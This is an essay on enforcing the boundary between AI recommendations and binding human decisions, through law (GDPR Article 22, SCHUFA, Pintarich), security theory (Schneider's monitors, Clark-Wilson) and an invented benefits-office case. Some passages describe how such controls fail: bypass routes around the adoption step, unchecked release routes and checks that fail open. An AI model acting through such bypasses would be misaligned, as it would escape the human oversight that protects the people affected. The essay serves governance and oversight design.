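# Enforcing the Boundary Between AI Recommendations and Binding Decisions in Software

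## Recommendations, decisions and the act of adoption

Hospitals, insurers, benefits agencies and courts use AI models in individual cases, for example to assess which patient to see first, which claim to pay or which household owes money back. Many of them say that the model only recommends and a person decides. An organisation can enforce this boundary between a proposal and a binding outcome in two ways. Under policy enforcement, managers instruct and train staff, audit the results and sanction people who break the rule. Under structural enforcement, engineers build software that blocks any outcome nobody has adopted.

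A *recommendation* is a model output that proposes an outcome for a case and has no force of its own. An *authoritative decision* is a recorded outcome that other people and systems must act on, or may act on without reopening the case. *Adoption* is the act by which an authorised person makes a proposed outcome their own decision. It should leave an *adoption record*, which is stored evidence of who adopted what, when and under what authority. Some software developers already keep recommendations and decisions separate when they work with coding agents. *Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores an agent's proposal and the decision on it as separate records. The decision record names the authorised actor, the governing policy and the rationale, and ties them to the exact change under review. A rejected proposal stays on file but does not change the agreed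 state of the project.

### One case, from output to deduction

In an invented benefits office, a model compares employers' payroll reports each night with the earnings that claimants have declared. For one claimant it finds four months in which the reported wages exceed the declared ones, and it calculates an overpayment of 460 euros a month. It adds the row "recover 1,840 euros from this claimant" to a table of proposals, with the payroll entries and a confidence score attached. At this point the claimant owes nothing, and nobody in the office may act as though she did.

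Two days later a caseworker opens the file. One of the four wage entries might be back pay for work the claimant did before the claim began, in which case the right figure would be 1,380 euros. The caseworker calls the employer, learns that the entry is ordinary pay, and adopts the proposal. The office's database now records "recover 1,840 euros from this claimant" again, this time with the caseworker's name, the time of the decision, and the delegation that allows staff of that grade to order recoveries of that size. The office writes to the claimant and releases a recovery order to the payment system, which takes 115 euros from each of her next sixteen monthly payments.

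The wording is the same in both places, and only the status differs. *Two Concepts of Constitutive Rules* (Hage, 2018) uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that fits this case. A woman fills her trolley from a shopping list while a detective follows her and writes down everything she takes, so the two lists end up the same. But if the trolley differs from the shopper's list, the mistake is in what she took, whereas if it differs from the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. The parallel is loose because a recommendation does more than report, but the same test works in the benefits office. If the model's row does not match the facts of the case, the row is wrong and the caseworker discards it, whereas if the payment ledger does not match the adopted decision, the ledger is wrong and somebody has to correct it.

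The *commit* is the step at which a decision takes effect, here the release of the recovery order. The term comes from database engineering. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) derived the idea from contract law, where parties negotiate until a signature, handshake or nod binds them. A database transaction either commits or aborts, and once it has committed, only a further "compensating" transaction can alter its effects. This section uses the term more narrowly than Gray, because saving the model's row in the proposals table is also a database commit but binds nobody. His point about compensation still applies. If the recovery turns out to be a mistake, the office can repay the claimant in June, but she will still have been short of money in March.

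The payment system reads its instructions from the office's *system of record*, the database whose entries an organisation treats as official. Suppose a programmer, to save a step, had made the payment system read from the table of proposals instead. The claimant's bank statement would show the same deductions, but no caseworker would have decided to make them. This is a *bypass*, a route by which an outcome takes effect without passing through the adoption step.

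### The rule and its neighbours

The rule under discussion runs: no model output binds anyone until an authorised person has explicitly adopted it.

"Output" includes scores and flags. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) mentions fraud-detection systems that halt benefit payments whenever the software flags someone as a probable fraudster. The rule covers such a flag because it stops the claimant's money, even if it contains no written proposal. "Authorised" means that whoever adopts the output must have the power to decide this type of case and this amount. "Explicitly" means that silence does not count as adoption. An office breaks the rule if its proposals take effect after ten days unless somebody objects, however many people had the chance to object.

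The word "person" matters too, because an organisation can separate advice from action even if nobody ever adopts the outcome of an individual case. In the architecture of *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), the AI system supplies probabilistic evidence, a candidate recommendation and a confidence score, but it does not determine execution. A quantitative governance policy stands between the recommendation and its execution, and sets how much authority the output receives.

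The rule does not guarantee good judgement. A caseworker who adopts three hundred proposals an hour without reading them technically complies with it, though the result may not legally count as a human decision.

People often confuse the adoption rule with other safeguards. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" as too thin and lists four properties a system should have instead: authorised personnel can reject or override an output; they can see which model, data and rules shaped it; ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to higher levels of review; and the output cannot directly trigger kinetic, coercive or strategically consequential action. The last property, which the paper calls "non-self-execution", is the closest to the adoption rule but is still weaker. If a clerk forwards the model's list to the payment system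 unread, the clerk has prevented self-execution, but nobody has adopted the list.

An office can explain its decisions, hear appeals and audit its cases well and still break the adoption rule. Suppose the invented office gives every claimant a clear account of the model's reasoning, offers a quick appeal and audits a sample of cases each quarter, but lets the payment system deduct money straight from the proposals table. A claimant who lost 115 euros would know why and could win it back, and the auditors might count her case among the quarter's errors, but only after the money had been taken. An office with an opaque model and no appeal could also follow the adoption rule in every case and still treat people badly.

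### Rules that regulate and rules that constitute

The philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules helps to sort the ways of keeping such a rule. Regulative rules govern conduct that exists anyway. Americans drive on the right because of a rule, but they would drive without it. Constitutive rules create the conduct they govern, so a person who ignores enough of the rules of chess is not playing chess. Searle (2018) writes in *Constitutive Rules* that regulative rules typically take the form of an imperative ("Drive on the right!"), while constitutive rules take the form "x counts as y in context c".

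Constitutive rules also build on one another. Uttering a certain sentence counts as making a promise, certain promises count as undertaking a legal obligation, and certain obligations count as getting married. The benefits office's rules work in the same way. The caseworker's entry counts as adoption, adoption by someone with the right delegation counts as the office's decision, and the office's decision counts as establishing a debt of 1,840 euros. The last step creates what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. In this case, the payment team gains permission to make deductions, and the claimant acquires a duty to repay.

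The two kinds of rule differ most visibly when someone breaks them. Hildebrandt (2008), in *Legal and Technological Normativity*, compares a driver who exceeds the speed limit with a couple who fail to register their marriage where the law requires registration. The driver is still driving, but the couple are not married. "Staff must not treat model outputs as decisions" is like the speed limit, because an employee who ignores it has misbehaved but the deduction still goes ahead. "Only an outcome that an authorised person has adopted counts as a decision" is like the registration requirement, because an output that no authorised person has adopted is not a decision, even a defective one.

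Hindriks and Guala, in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, argue that constitutive rules are only systems of regulative rules with some new terms added. On that view, the sentence about what counts as a decision is shorthand for instructions not to deduct money, enter a debt or write to the claimant unless an authorised person has adopted the outcome. Roversi defends constitutive rules, arguing that instructions and new terms cannot explain why participants react as they do to an institution's underlying purpose. The disagreement seems to matter little for software, because an engineer still has to decide either way what the payment system does when the adoption is missing.

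### From a rule on paper to a rule in software

A constitutive rule does not by itself stop a payment system from taking money. Hage distinguishes two ways in which words can change the world. A father who shouts "stop!" at a child near a busy road may cause her to stop, while someone who baptises a ship changes its name through a rule or convention. Legal effects are of the second kind. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* describes legal effect as "neither caused nor logically inferred but constituted by speech acts", such as deciding a judgment. A payment system that reads the proposals table, however, works purely by causation. It takes 115 euros from a claimant who has no debt, and the constitutive rule only gives her lawyer a good argument for challenging the deduction afterwards.

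Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, have put this gap into formal terms. They model a process as a network of states and actions, and write can_M(a, t) when agent a is able to perform action t in state M. Separately, they list the powers that each agent holds, writing pow(a, t) for a's authority to perform t. In the simplest case, where each power covers one action, a state is legitimate only if

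can_M(a, t) ⇒ pow(a, t)

for every agent and every action, so that nobody is able to do what they have no authority to do. Their example is a broker who sells goods on an owner's behalf. When the broker goes bankrupt, the authority to sell lapses, but the goods are still in the shop and the process still allows a sale. Marino and colleagues call this an illegitimate ability. The payment system in the bypass case has one too.

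They then prove that the abilities that can arise in a process do not depend on the policy. Rewriting the policy can grant or withdraw authority, but removing an unauthorised ability requires changing the process or which agents can act in it. The alternative is to grant the missing authority, which in the benefits office would mean making the model's output binding. Marino and colleagues set aside such repairs as expansions that need their own justification.

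The proof is short because the model defines a policy as a set of rules that switch powers and duties on and off and never block an action. The proof therefore clarifies the problem but does not settle how real offices behave. Agents in the model can choose not to do what they are able to do, and training, audit and sanctions influence that choice. If caseworkers almost never release a recovery that has not been adopted, their remaining ability to do so may do little harm, but how often they release one is an empirical question.

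Researchers who study systems of interacting software agents call the two approaches *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible by construction, and *enforcement*, which detects and punishes them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between them as an architectural decision. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that regimentation leaves no room for circumstances in which people ought to break the rule, as when a driver has to speed in an emergency. Similarly, a hospital ward at night sometimes cannot wait for a required signature, though a benefits office usually can.

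Structural enforcement in the benefits office would build the written rule into the software. The payment system would read only from the decisions table, which would reject any row without an adoption record, and the model's account would have no permission to write there. An output would then remain a proposal until someone adopted it. Hildebrandt's 2008 article describes a physical counterpart, the Berlin key, which the sociologist Bruno Latour made famous. A resident has to push the key through the keyhole to the far side of the door and, after going in, can close the door only by turning the key and locking it, so the building doesn't need a notice asking residents to lock up.

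A row in a system of record ordinarily represents a decision without being the decision. In Smith and Searle (2003), *The Construction of Social Reality*, Barry Smith makes the same distinction about money. He objects that a trace on a bank's computer disk represents money without being money, just as an IOU records a debt without being the debt, and Searle concedes the point about the disk. Forging an adoption record therefore does not make a decision, and deleting a genuine one does not cancel what the claimant owes. An institution can, however, make the entry part of what constitutes the act, as the law does when it requires couples to register a marriage. If the benefits office wants a missing row to mean that there is no decision, its regulations have to give the row that role, because the software cannot.

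An organisation has four kinds of tool for enforcing the adoption rule. Policy is written instruction backed by training, audit and sanctions. Caseworkers learn not to release a recovery they have not checked, and managers sample the files. A data constraint is a condition that a record must meet before a database or data format accepts it. With such a constraint, the database rejects a recovery order that has no adopter. An access control limits which person or program may read, write, sign or carry out something, and could block every route from the model's account to the payment system. Workflow design covers the order of steps, the information on the screen and the effort a caseworker must make before the case can move on. It might show the payroll entries before the model's figure.

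Some designers reject the premise that a person should be involved in every case. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) holds that confining AI to an advisory role leads to an impasse, as does letting it act without a framework. It places the human "not in every act, but where the rules are set", and reserves for people the acts that commit the organisation. The book acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the results. Its proposal and the adoption rule give different answers for a modest recovery with clear payroll evidence, the sort of case the invented office handles by the thousand. Should software prevent such a recovery from taking effect until an authorised person adopts it, are policy, training and audit enough, or should some outputs bind without anyone adopting them first?

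## How the law tells a human decision from a formal signature

A court can treat a model's output as a decision even if the organisation using it calls it a recommendation. Judges have treated a credit score as a decision although a bank formally had the final say, and they have held that an official letter was not a decision because nobody had made up their mind. When a person did sign, courts and regulators look at what that person knew, read and had the power to change.

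### When an output already counts as the decision

The leading European case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

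The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, with exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or that the person explicitly consents to. The Court held that producing the score was itself a decision. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases", so the score played a determining role even though the banks were the ones refusing the loans. The judges reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, the customer could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would owe her none if it had decided nothing, and the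 bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

On this reasoning, the status of an output depends on what its recipients do with it. The same score could be a recommendation if banks often depart from it and a decision if they hardly ever do. The Court set no percentage threshold. Suppose caseworkers in the invented benefits office adopt 98 of every 100 recoveries the model proposes. A claimant's lawyer could argue that the proposals determine the outcome, and the office could reply that its staff check the payroll entries and the model is usually right. The adoption rate cannot settle the argument, because it can be the same whether staff carefully check a good model's proposals or don't check them at all. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it is also less clear than the Court found that a score can be a decision at all.

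The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden, which, Michalsons notes, had to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU built on this ruling. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. They did not say how closely a company must follow a score before the score counts as the decision.

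The Federal Court of Australia considered the reverse situation in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where a letter looked like a decision but no official had made one. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office 1,156,787.72 Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest that he had asked it to waive. In December 2014 he received a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of 839,115.43 dollars, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office still treated most of the interest as due. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, testified that he had keyed details into a template for bulk letters and had not read the letter before it was sent. He had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed that he lacked the power to waive so much.

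Two of the three judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant but ruled against him. They held that an officer could waive the interest only by reaching a conclusion on the request and then expressing it in some outward act. No officer had adopted the letter before it went out, so it was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that an authority cannot disown a letter because its system printed something other than what its officer thought, just as it could not if the officer had dictated a letter, received it back with errors and signed it unread. Kerr added that expecting a human mental process behind every decision might soon be out of date.

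The majority's test denies force to outcomes that nobody chose, which sounds protective, but here it protected the tax office from its own letter, to the detriment of a man who had borrowed money in reliance on it. Software that held each letter until the officer had opened it would have given Celantano a chance to delete the sentence about interest, although he might have approved the letter without reading it.

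The judgment has limits, because the majority called the facts "quite unusual" and accepted that some decisions need no separate act of thought. They discussed an earlier case in which a council gave one organisation a permit for a beach polo tournament and so refused a rival that wanted the same beach on the same day. Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a more flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

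Australian legislators can avoid the problem by giving a computer's output legal force directly. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, cite a count of 46 provisions in federal Acts, as of 2024, that let a computer make administrative decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want a bill drafted, says such arrangements need legislation that expressly authorizes them and names a responsible person by position or title. The legislation typically provides that the computer's decision "is taken to be made" by that person, so the law in effect treats a minister or department head as having adopted the decision, even though they may never see the case.

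A bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme, which the government introduced in May 2026, would go further. Brennan and colleagues point to a clause that would let programs exercise discretion, make evaluative judgments and form a "state of mind", the element missing in Pintarich. They know of no precedent for this in Australian law and recommend that Parliament generally not allow such judgments to be automated, except where the discretion clearly benefits the person affected.

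### What the person has to do

Article 22 does not explain how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". They said that oversight has to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review should cover all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's practice of having staff review fraud signals before it deactivated drivers' accounts. The court found the human role little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

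Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" but lets ministers specify what counts by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers should expect to need a person who is actively and genuinely involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and is entitled to change the outcome.

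Many employers seem to fall short of that. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* describes a regulator's report that drew on contact with more than 30 employers and found they often relied solely on recruitment tools without effective human oversight.

California's privacy regulator wrote the most explicit test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to an article in the National Law Review, a business falls outside the rules only if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A recruiter who understands the tool but isn't allowed to depart from its ranking fails the test, as does one who is allowed to depart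 from it but never looks at an application.

All three jurisdictions require the reviewer to have authority to change the outcome. Under the EU guidelines and the Californian rules, the reviewer should also look beyond the output. The account of the British position emphasizes timing, which matters when a system acts first and invites objections later. None of the three sets a minimum review time per case.

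The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to federal departments' systems even if they only give information or an assessment to an officer who makes the final decision. The department rates each system's likely impact on a four-level scale. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

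Article 14 of the EU's AI Act differs from all of these because it puts duties on the companies that build high-risk systems as well as on those that use them. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it oneself), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Where feasible, developers must build these measures in before selling the system. These design requirements are mostly weaker than the adoption rule, because even a system with a well-designed override button can act on every output that nobody overrides.

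For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a camera feed, Article 14 bars the user from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people, which in effect makes an adoption record a legal requirement. EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where it would be disproportionate.

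The rules also differ in what follows when nobody is meaningfully involved, and not all of them apply yet.

| Rule | Consequence if no person is meaningfully involved | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Prohibition, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | In force since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Generally lawful, with rights to information, human intervention and challenge; stricter limits for sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026 |
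| California's rules | Duties to give notice and access and, with exceptions, an opt-out | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Prohibition at the two higher impact levels | In force; revised in June 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Breach of the two-person check for biometric matches; other high-risk systems need only allow effective oversight | Applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems |

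These AI Act rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, postponed this by 16 months. The strictest design requirement in the table therefore does not yet apply to anyone.

Britain has changed what happens when a decision fails the test. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. If a British employer's recruiter approves every rejection unread, the employer has made an automated decision. That is usually allowed, but the employer must give the applicant an explanation and a chance to contest the result. A German employer doing the same would need one of the exceptions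 in Article 22.

### Older law on empty signatures

Courts dealt with signatures that had no judgement behind them long before people began approving AI output. After the American housing crash, mortgage companies supported foreclosures with sworn statements from employees who claimed personal knowledge of the loans. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of their contents. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court upheld an order that the lender pay the homeowner's legal costs because of one such statement. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement of about 25 billion dollars with the federal government and 49 states. To address the cause of the empty signatures, the settlement banned volume-based pay that encouraged staff to hurry.

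Those affidavits were false because they claimed knowledge of the file that the signer did not have. Under American debt collection law, a lawyer's signature on a collection letter implies a similar claim. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency had mailed letters with a printed copy of the signature of Philip Jackson, its part-time general counsel. Jackson had approved the wording and the mailing procedure, but had not looked at the file of the debtor, Clomon, or formed any view of the case. The appeals court found the letters misleading because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the particular debtor. A federal district court applied the same idea to lawsuits in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014), where a lawyer had spent about four seconds on a complaint. An appeals court later sent that case back over whether Bock had standing to sue.

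A 2021 federal regulation gives debt collection lawyers a safe harbour if a lawyer personally drafts or reviews the court filing and reviews the information supporting it. Legislators have written narrower rules of this kind for other professions, such as those on physicians' review of insurance denials and on signing prescriptions.

Government officials get more protection from such questions. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence. By the time the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the traders had questioned the Secretary under oath about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The Court said this should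 never have happened and compared it to questioning a judge about how he reached a verdict. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but challengers largely lost the most direct way of proving that they hadn't.

Officials' protection from questioning has an exception that matters for adoption records. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court accepted that when officials have made no formal findings, questioning them may be the only way to learn why they acted. Where findings exist, a challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. An agency that records formal findings is therefore much harder to question than one that doesn't, even if nobody thought about the case. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the agency itself relied on its officer's account of his own thoughts.

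The rule against acting under dictation applies to officials who think about a case but let someone else decide it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English court quashed a refusal of permission to extract gravel because the minister's policy was to refuse whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. The minister had handed the decision to a colleague with no legal power to make it. The rule does not neatly fit a caseworker who always follows the model by choice, because a program is not an official giving orders. The resemblance is much closer if managers forbid staff to depart from the output. Brennan and colleagues report that assessors of older Australians' care needs must accept the outcomes that an assessment tool generates. Such an instruction looks like dictation if the law leaves that decision to the assessor. If the law gives it to the tool,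 the assessor's name on the file does not show who decided. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) describes a private member's bill that would give people the power to override such results, though the government seems unlikely to support it.

### Four hard examples

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office approves three hundred recoveries in an hour, or one every twelve seconds. Under the EU guidelines this is almost certainly a token gesture, so the recoveries are automated decisions and unlawful unless legislation authorises them. Under British law, the office would instead owe its claimants safeguards. The reasoning in *Clomon* also counts against the caseworker, who has formed no opinion about any particular claimant. But twelve seconds might be enough if all three hundred overpayments came from one mistaken bank transfer, and the caseworker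 had already investigated the transfer and checked the list against it. None of these laws requires software that slows the caseworker down. They describe the human involvement required, and the office can choose between training, audit and a redesigned screen to achieve it.

Approval by time-out, which the adoption rule excludes, is also harder to defend in law. Silence does not count as review under any of the tests of human involvement, though legislators can give it a legal effect. Under the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), a request for reassessment would count as refused if the disability agency did not decide on it within 90 days. Under the EU's Services Directive, many business permits count as granted if the authority misses its deadline. In both cases the legislature authorises the outcome in place of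 an official, and the applicant gains either a right of review or the permit itself. A time-out that takes money from a claimant has neither justification unless a statute provides one. The two-person check for biometric matches rules out approval by time-out, so from December 2027 the software or the procedure around it will have to wait for both confirmations unless the exception applies.

A supervisor might instead approve a whole class of cases in advance, such as every recovery under 200 euros where two payroll records agree. Jackson approved the collection letters this way, and that was not enough to make them his. Public bodies are further constrained because an official with discretion may not commit in advance to ignoring the merits of individual cases. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that Senate committees will look for automated systems that fetter discretion by applying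 fixed criteria inflexibly. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act if legislation permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a benefit due to anyone a certain database lists as a citizen, which would qualify. The small recovery would qualify only if the statute fixed the amount and left nothing to weigh, such as hardship or the agency's own error. A standing approval that meets these conditions is lawful because the legislature has allowed the system's output to be binding, so the supervisor's signature adds little.

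The law most readily accepts a decision in which a caseworker reads the payroll entries, agrees with the model's draft, changes two words and signs. No test counts the edits, and the Supreme Court allowed deciders to rely on analysis by others in 1936. But a caseworker who never opened the payroll file could also change two words, by correcting the spelling of the claimant's name. A court reviewing the decision may be unable to tell these cases apart, and may not try. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), in which visa applicants wanted to see the working notes produced with Chinook, a processing tool that immigration officers use. The judge refused because an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the stated reasons hold up. A decision signed unread can therefore survive judicial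 review if the model writes good reasons for it. A log entry showing that the caseworker opened the payroll file before signing would be better evidence than the edits that the caseworker had adopted the draft as their own decision, though it could not show that they had understood the file.

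## What policy can enforce and what software can enforce

Software can enforce only the part of the adoption rule that it can check. It can act only on events that reach it, such as a click, a login or a payment request, so an engineer first has to restate the rule in terms of such events.

### The rule as a property of a log

Suppose the invented benefits office keeps one log that lists every relevant event in order, e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. The event adopt(p, c, x) means that person p adopts outcome x for case c. The event decide(c, x) means that outcome x takes effect in case c, here because the office releases the recovery order. The log also contains every grant and withdrawal of authority, so the earlier entries settle whether p had the power to adopt x in case c at the moment of event i. If so, auth_i(p, c, x) holds. The log satisfies the rule if, for every position j,

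e_j = decide(c, x) ⇒ for some i < j and some person p: e_i = adopt(p, c, x) and auth_i(p, c, x)

Every decision event must therefore follow an adoption event in which a person who had authority at that time adopted the same content for the same case.

Each condition catches a different fault. If the caseworker lowers the recovery to 1,380 euros and a program still releases the model's 1,840, the released contents differ from what the caseworker decided. If a clerk attaches her approval to the next claimant's file, the approval is for a different case. If the clerk's delegation ended on Friday, her approval on Monday is invalid, even if her login still works.

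The formula also leaves two gaps. One adoption could support two releases, so the office could collect the 1,840 euros twice. A caseworker who adopted a recovery in the morning and withdrew the adoption at noon also could not prevent its release that evening. Engineers can close both gaps by requiring a new adoption for each release, with no withdrawal between the adoption and the release. These additions are enforceable because, like the original formula, they refer only to events that have already happened.

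### What a monitor can stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a system run and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. He proved that these mechanisms can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that a specified bad thing never happens.

His argument starts from the fact that the monitor observes a single run, so the policy must apply to each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. The monitor has no information about the future, and the system could stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a bad beginning on the grounds that later events might repair it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows in a finite stretch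 of events and later events cannot undo it.

The adoption property qualifies because any log that breaks it contains a first decision event with no matching adoption before it. The log up to that point proves the violation, and a later adoption cannot fix it because the rule requires an earlier one. A monitor for the benefits office would store past adoptions and current delegations, check each release request for a match, and block any request without one. Basin et al. (2012) place history-based access control, in which permission depends on earlier events, in the same enforceable class.

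A monitor cannot enforce some of the office's other duties. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop working. Similarly, software can block every unadopted recovery but cannot ensure that somebody eventually reviews every proposal. "Somebody reviews every proposal within 90 days" is a safety property, since a missed deadline shows in a finite log, but the software still cannot enforce it because, as Schneider points out about a similar rule, a monitor cannot stop the clock. On day 91 the software could send a reminder, or it could let the proposal take effect, which would break the adoption rule.

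Schneider's theorem covers monitors that only observe and halt. Later researchers proved that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies beyond safety properties. Even these monitors can't enforce a rule that a caseworker must think about the case, because thinking isn't an action that software can insert.

### Consideration leaves no event

Software can log only proxies for whether a caseworker considered a case, such as how long she kept the payroll file open, whether she scrolled to the end, and whether she typed a reason. An engineer can require any of these before adoption, and "nobody adopts a recovery before opening the payroll file" is itself a safety property. But a caseworker can open the file without reading it, or consider the case without opening anything today because she investigated the wage entry yesterday.

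When software cannot enforce a goal exactly, engineers can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that guarantees it. In Schneider's example, a monitor cannot enforce exactly "no leaks", because whether a secret leaks depends partly on how the system would have behaved had the secret been different. The monitor can instead ban sending any message after reading a file, which prevents leaks by that route but also blocks many harmless messages. No useful rule of this kind can guarantee that a caseworker considers a recommendation before adopting it. A careless caseworker can complete the same clicks and waiting times as a careful one, so the only rule sure to block thoughtless adoptions is one that blocks every adoption.

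Automation bias is hard to detect for a related reason. To tell whether the caseworker followed the model instead of checking the figure herself, an office would have to know what she would have done if the model had proposed a different figure, and the log records only what she did with this one. The office can estimate the tendency over many cases, for instance by planting proposals it knows are wrong, but it can't test for it in a single case before releasing the money.

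### How untrusted input becomes a trusted record

Business computing had a version of this problem long before AI recommendations existed. In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that military systems mainly protected secrets, whereas businesses mainly needed to keep fraud and error out of their records.

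The Clark-Wilson model divides data into constrained data items, which are the records a business relies on, and unconstrained data items, which are everything else, such as keyboard input. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must, for every possible input, either turn it into a valid constrained item or reject it. The system also keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and every procedure writes to an append-only log.

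In the benefits office, the model's row in the proposals table is unconstrained data, whatever its confidence score, and the decision record is constrained data. Adoption is the procedure that turns a proposal into a decision record, and the delegations list who may run it. Clark and Wilson also required separation of duties, so whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. The engineer who approves the adoption screen therefore could not adopt recoveries. They separated duties because a computer usually cannot check whether its records match the world. If different employees order, receive and pay for goods, falsifying a record requires collusion. The caseworker's phone call to the employer serves a similar purpose, much of which is lost if she relies instead on a summary written by the model that made the proposal.

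Clark and Wilson sorted their requirements into *enforcement rules*, which the computer applies, and *certification rules*, which people satisfy by examining the system. The computer can check that a user is on the list, but people have to check that the list separates duties sensibly and that each procedure does what it should.

Adoption fits the model imperfectly. Clark and Wilson had programs in mind, and a certifier can in principle work out what a program will do with any input. In adoption, the most important step is a person's judgment. A certifier can confirm that the screen shows the right payroll entries and records the right name, but cannot certify in advance how the caseworker will judge each proposal. "Constrained" here means only that the record came through the proper channel, so the record may still be wrong.

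### Three demands on the check itself

Security engineers call a component that checks every attempted access a *reference monitor*. Since the early 1970s, they have required that every request pass through it, that nobody it controls can tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

The first demand is hard to meet in an old organisation. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the policy's author must find them all. The benefits office might release a recovery through the caseworker's screen, a nightly batch job, a spreadsheet that the finance team uploads, or a deduction from back payments. If the office checks only three of these routes, a recovery can still go out unchecked through the fourth. A crash can also let an action bypass a check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes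 checks on AI agents' actions that are deliberately "fail-open", meaning that the action goes ahead if the check crashes, so that faulty checks do not block legitimate work. It seems better to hold a recovery order when its check crashes, because the office loses little by waiting a day.

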